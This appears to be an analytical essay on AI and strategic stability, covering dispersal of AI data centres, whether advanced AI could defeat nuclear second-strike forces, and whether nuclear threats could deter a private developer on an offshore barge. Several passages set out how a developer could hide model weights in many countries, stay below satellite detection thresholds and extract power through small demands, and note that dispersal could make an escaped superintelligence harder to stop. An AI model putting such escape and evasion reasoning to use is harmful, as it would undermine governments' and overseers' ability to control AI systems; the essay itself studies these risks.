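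The conclusion depends on whether a first strike would prevent retaliation. Suppose either an attack or a retaliatory strike would destroy the planet it hit. A government on Earth would risk an attack by Mars if it waited and retaliation if it struck first, so striking first is safer only if an attack is more likely than retaliation. If Earth's leaders put the chance of an attack at 5% and the chance of retaliation at 50%, waiting carries a tenth of the risk. However, each side's fear makes the other more likely to attack, which could raise the 5% figure. Hidden or widely scattered weapons would raise the 50% figure.

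Critics also doubt that people on the two planets would become such strangers to each other. Letters between Britain and Australia once took months, but Australians did not want to attack Britain. People on Mars and Earth could follow the same news, study on each other's planet and exchange weapons inspectors. If there were also settlements on the Moon or elsewhere, they might punish an attacker. Supporters reply that technology now changes societies much faster than it did in the age of sail. The danger is real, but the argument does not show that war is inevitable. It also concerns a time centuries away, whereas the pressure to act before Mars became independent could begin once a settlement there could make its own chips.

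### Spreading out to survive an attack

MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. An opposing proposal would make them harder to destroy by spreading data centres and power plants over many sites, and eventually over several planets. It borrows from computer security, where defenders accept that no system is perfectly safe and try to make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile. Its supporters argue that a government would be less tempted to strike first if it knew its rival's AI would survive.

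Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, though they do not call for moving AI off the planet. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can cope however the technology develops.

A remote developer could use the same method against states. If the founder divided the cluster among ten sites, and states had an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, they would have only a 35% chance of destroying all ten (0.9¹⁰). Each site would use about 10 megawatts, the level below which satellite searches become much less reliable.

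Splitting the project across ten sites would also require more staff, more deliveries and perhaps ten hosts, and a single informer might know about every site. Slow links between the sites would make it harder to train one large model. If states destroyed nine of the sites, the founder would have only about 6,700 chips left.

A finished model is much easier to protect, because the founder could hide copies of the weights in ten countries. To stop anyone from using the model again, states would have to find every copy or keep anyone who held one away from suitable chips. No police force on Earth could reach a copy on Mars.

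Supporters of dispersing AI systems over many sites admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to stop if it escaped human control. Governments that dispersed their own systems to survive an attack would be taking the same risk.

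## Would nuclear weapons protect states from an AI developer?

Any of the nine nuclear-armed states could threaten to destroy a developer that tried to dominate it, even if the developer could defeat its army. But strategists developed the theory of nuclear deterrence for conflicts between states, so deterrence may not work against a developer that consists of a founder and fifty staff on a barge.

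### The argument from retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, think AI probably won't let any state dominate its nuclear rivals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they argue that the main nuclear states will probably keep their second-strike capability even if a rival has much better AI. A state with this capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that no gain would be worth such retaliation. If both claims are true, a state with a lead in AI cannot force a nuclear state to give way on anything it considers vital.

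Winter-Levy draws on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome, and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war, tends to win. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the US has limited ability to coerce Russia. The United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic resources and still struggle to coerce it. A government defending its own territory or survival usually cares more than the government threatening them, so a weaker state can resist a stronger one.

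The argument rules out only the kind of domination that a nuclear state would risk losing its cities to prevent. Sanctions, spying and wars in other countries would still be possible.

### Submarines

To remove a rival's second-strike capability, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons before launch, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Missile submarines are the hardest to destroy because they are hard to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are very quiet. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

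AI could search for missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and from radar satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine it found. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of drones, and most current models can't operate for long. A state defending its submarines could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines near home, where their own sensors can protect them.

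Sanchez reviews AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, and finds that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offers a real improvement in submarine detection, though a modest one. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the new technologies can protect submarines as well as threaten them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

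That forecast might not hold if AI greatly sped up research. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines might then be obsolete before its first patrol. Research on hiding submarines could speed up too, so the scenario only gives a reason to doubt the forecast.

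Even an attacker with a very good detection system might fail to destroy all of a state's submarines. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance that at least one survives |
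|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could destroy the attacker's major cities. At 95%, the attacker would accept a 40% risk of that.

But the chances of finding each submarine might not be independent. If a new sensor had a 95% chance of exposing every submarine and a 5% chance of exposing none, the attacker would have a 95% chance of destroying all ten. A single breakthrough that worked against the whole fleet would be much more dangerous than a gradual improvement in finding each submarine. Small fleets are also less protected. Britain and France each normally keep only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would need to find just one from each country.

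The United States came closer to tracking a whole fleet during the Cold War. Between the 1960s and the 1980s it followed many Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but Winter-Levy says the Americans could never have destroyed its entire arsenal.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. Crews can move the trucks at night, park them in tunnels or hide them under netting. AI is better suited to finding trucks than submarines, because satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and military parades have supplied pictures for training a recognition system. An attacker could fire nuclear warheads across the whole area where a truck might be, without knowing its exact position. Software that narrowed the area would reduce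 the number of warheads needed.

Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries keep these trucks in garrisons at fixed locations in peacetime. An attacker who struck without warning would therefore have to find only a handful of submarines, but would need to hit everything else before leaders could respond. Pimpale thinks missiles the attacker fired from its own submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a counterstrike. If the attacker's preparations leaked, the defender could disperse the trucks, which would make the attack much harder.

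*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that submarines and mobile missiles might lose the concealment that protects them. But AI could also help the side that is hiding. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could insert false images into satellite feeds, or direct underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise expect new technologies to improve deception and attack warning as well as surveillance. Many useful countermeasures, such as building dummy trucks and hanging netting over roads, are also simple enough for a state that is years behind in AI.

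### Missile defence

An attacker who missed some of a state's nuclear weapons would have to shoot down any missiles the state launched. A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China travels at about twenty times the speed of sound and arrives in less than thirty minutes. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each missile, and each interceptor hit or missed independently, it would have a 96% chance of stopping any given missile (1 − 0.45⁴). The 44 interceptors would be enough for eleven missiles, but the chance of stopping all eleven would be only 63%, and decoys would reduce it further.

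AI could improve these odds by distinguishing warheads from decoys or by helping to design cheaper interceptors. But rivals could disguise their missile tests to mislead the AI and build more decoys for less than the interceptors cost. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one.

Missile defence is much more useful after a first strike. Suppose a state has 300 missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one on the ground. On average, 15 would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be practically zero. If the attacker could also shoot down 90% of the survivors, each of the original missiles would have a 0.5% chance of getting through, and the chance that none did would rise to 22% (0.995³⁰⁰). Few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds,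 but the calculation shows why Pimpale considers missile defence essential to any such attack.

The defender could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a state could try to smuggle a weapon into its rival's territory before a war began.

### Command systems

An attacker might instead try to cut a rival's leaders off from their weapons. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help a first strike, though he finds its chances of success hard to assess. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the US nuclear command network, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250. Nuclear states invest heavily in backup networks, some of which run on different software and frequencies. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

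Delaney notes that commanders can also keep important systems disconnected from outside networks. Delaney expects that perhaps dozens of warheads would remain usable after a more speculative attack, in which tiny drones block the launchers.

The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear war. Cutting off the leaders also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a counterattack if its leaders had been killed. A successful hack would be more likely to delay retaliation than to stop it, but a delay might give the attacker time to find more of the weapons.

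### How much retaliation is too much?

Winter-Levy describes two views of an attack that destroys most of an arsenal. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI could give its owner an advantage even if a first strike would not destroy every weapon, because a state that expected to suffer less could make more credible threats.

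Leaders have so far been cautious. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. The temptation to attack might be stronger if a president believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world through AI. Winter-Levy expects the fear of nuclear war to restrain leaders even then, because they know what such a war would look like and can only guess at the results of losing an AI race.

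### Could a large AI lead disarm a nuclear state?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. He expected better sensors to find even the quietest of today's submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to enter the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

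Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. But the war also shows that hidden missiles are hard to destroy. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force survey found no firm proof that they had destroyed any.

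He also mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of them. At that rate, about three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through.

Neither example rules out an invention nobody has thought of yet. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) accept that Aschenbrenner could be right but are not convinced. They point out that nuclear weapons are a fairly primitive technology, so they may offer an AI system little to hack. They also warn against assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything.

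Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. A nuclear state is in danger if its rival turns better AI into military advantage faster than the state can adapt. The state would probably notice sensors spreading through the oceans or interceptors going into orbit, but it might not notice its rival using better software to analyse existing intelligence.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that even AI short of superintelligence could threaten arsenals by making military hardware cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the offence could run out first. Much of the cost of such equipment is for engineering and paperwork, which AI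 could do. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

With costs that low, Pimpale thinks a state could afford satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could gain the ability to disarm a rival within two to five years, and that only the United States and China could plausibly try. But rivals would see most of this construction. Starlink needed years to launch about a tenth as many satellites, and the United States leads China in AI by only months, so either country would probably need a much larger lead to finish such a project before the other caught up.

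*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay, argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time to improve its AI and find new ways to guarantee retaliation. If the state doesn't do both, its arsenal will eventually become obsolete. The essay predicts that China will manage this because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but hardly any capacity to compete in AI, so a richer rival might outlast it, as the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. Smaller nuclear states have fewer warheads and generally depend more on other countries, which makes them easier to disarm or pressure.

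This argument is hard to reconcile with Winter-Levy's point that simple countermeasures can be enough for a defender. North Korea has deterred far richer enemies for two decades. But none of those enemies made a century of technological progress in a decade, and nobody knows whether netting and decoys would still work against one that did.

Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the breakthrough never happened. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that AI which reliably located submarines could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A nervous government might let more officers order a launch, or build an automatic system like Perimeter. Either step would make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely.

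### When the opponent is a private developer

A private developer could not easily carry out the attacks that Aschenbrenner and Pimpale describe. The founder's 67,000 chips would not supply satellites, drone factories or 100,000 interceptors. A founder who had rejected every government might also have to disable nine nuclear arsenals. If the founder had an independent 90% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all nine would be 39%.

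Pruet and colleagues describe conditions that could make private developers more dangerous. They think private spending on advanced AI may already exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. They also warn that if powerful AI needs little computing power, small groups might be able to develop destabilising weapons.

A state would have to know who had attacked it before it could retaliate against a developer. Early-warning satellites detect a missile launch within minutes and show where it came from, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know for months who was responsible, or may not notice the attack, as happened in the Medicare breach. A government that used nuclear weapons against the wrong target would kill innocent people and might start another war.

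The state would also need a target. It could target the founder's barge, but a torpedo could sink that, so a nuclear weapon would add nothing. A nuclear strike on the barge would also leave copies of the model weights on other continents intact.

Finally, the target would have to contain something the developer valued more than what it hoped to gain. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader points out that an AI system's owner can spread it over many sites and restore it from backups after an attack. The author replies that actors who care mostly about long-term results, or who accept great risks, might attack with a smaller lead than a democracy would need. A founder with no cities to protect could be such an actor, and nuclear weapons threaten the founder's life no more effectively than conventional ones.

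The United States had about 10,000 nuclear weapons when al-Qaeda attacked it in September 2001. They did not deter the attackers, and the United States responded with aircraft, special forces and Afghan allies.

A nuclear threat is even harder to believe when the developer works among other states' citizens. If the founder moved to an office in Singapore, a nuclear attack there could kill hundreds of thousands of people who had no part in the project. A barge in mid-ocean has far fewer bystanders, though its crew may come from a dozen countries. If a developer at an isolated site built a robot army that could defeat a state's conventional forces, the state might well use a nuclear weapon as a last resort. So nuclear weapons offer states some protection against a developer that builds its own military force, and more if it does so far from other people.

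### Threats that nobody would believe

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are believable only when a state's most important interests are at stake. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not consider Ukraine's survival worth risking nuclear war. Even attacks on nuclear states can fall below this threshold. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982, Britain fought back with conventional forces. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers. Russia had long said that an attack on its strategic forces could lead to a nuclear response.

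A developer could therefore do a great deal to a nuclear state without making nuclear retaliation likely.

| What the developer does to a nuclear state | Would a nuclear threat be believable? |
|---|---|
| Sends a robot army to overthrow the government | Yes, if conventional defences had failed |
| Tries to disable the state's nuclear weapons | Perhaps, if officials knew who was responsible |
| Shuts down banks or hospitals by hacking | Only if the damage was enormous and officials were sure who had caused it |
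| Arms the state's opponents in a foreign war | Very unlikely |
| Becomes the only supplier of something essential | No |
| Influences voters or officials through persuasion | No |

A developer could also gain power through many small demands. If each of thirty concessions reduced a government's remaining freedom of action by 5%, the government would keep about 21% of its original freedom (0.95³⁰), yet no single concession would be worth a nuclear war to prevent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this strategy between states as seriously risky, because nobody can reliably predict which demand a proud or frightened leader will refuse. A private developer would face the same risk but could stop at any point and keep what it had gained.

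Persuasion could make even the last demand look acceptable. According to the same essay, highly persuasive AI is likely to work well on people who have no AI help of their own, but is less of a concern for leaders whose own AI systems can check what they hear.

Nuclear weapons also don't protect a state from people who take over its government from within. In August 1991 officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The coup failed after three days because too many soldiers and citizens refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, broke up that December. If a developer used AI to carry out a successful coup in a nuclear state, it would gain control of the arsenal.

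### States without nuclear protection

About 150 of the UN's 193 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, have no nuclear weapons and no ally that has promised to use them on their behalf. The United States extends its nuclear protection to the other members of NATO, two of which have their own weapons, and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. Belarus has a similar promise from Russia.

A promise of protection may not be reliable. In 1961 the French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own nuclear force. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances in 1994 from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

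Allies would have even more reason for doubt if the threat came from a private developer. The United States might defend Japan against a Chinese invasion, but it would hardly threaten nuclear war because a company had taken over Japan's payment systems. It would be even less likely to do so if the company were American and the Pentagon depended on its products.

Goldstein and Salib expect that if nuclear deterrence survives, a state with far better AI could fight and win more wars in other countries while avoiding direct attacks on nuclear rivals. Most of the fighting would then be in states without nuclear protection. A private developer that wanted territory or influence would have the same reason to choose such a state. A small island state that leased land to the developer might have no army, and the developer's staff and machines could become stronger than the state's government.

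These states could still seek help from a stronger neighbour, cut the developer's supplies, or arrest its staff before it armed itself. But they would have no last resort if these measures failed.

### Could a developer have its own deterrent?

A developer might try to protect itself by threatening retaliation. A private nuclear weapon is the least likely means, because governments closely guard the necessary materials, as UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with a fortune that may have reached $1 billion, tried and failed to acquire nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. It used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, and police arrested its leader within two months.

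Advanced AI might give a developer other ways to threaten great harm, such as a cyberattack that would begin automatically if anyone seized the site. Governments might not believe the threat without a demonstration, and a demonstration would show them what to defend against. If they did believe it, they would have a vital interest in stopping the project. Governments that regarded the founder as one problem among many might have been less willing than the founder to risk a conflict, but they would become the more willing side once their own populations were in danger. They might also attack before the founder had finished preparing the threat.

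Some governments may wrongly suspect that a developer's satellites carry weapons. Pimpale notes that a state could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty. A developer that refused to let anyone inspect its satellites might therefore look more dangerous than it was and be more likely to provoke an attack.

A developer that hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on could also deter a government by threatening to withdraw its services, since destroying the cluster would cut off the same services. It could not make this threat often, because each threat would give customers another reason to switch suppliers.
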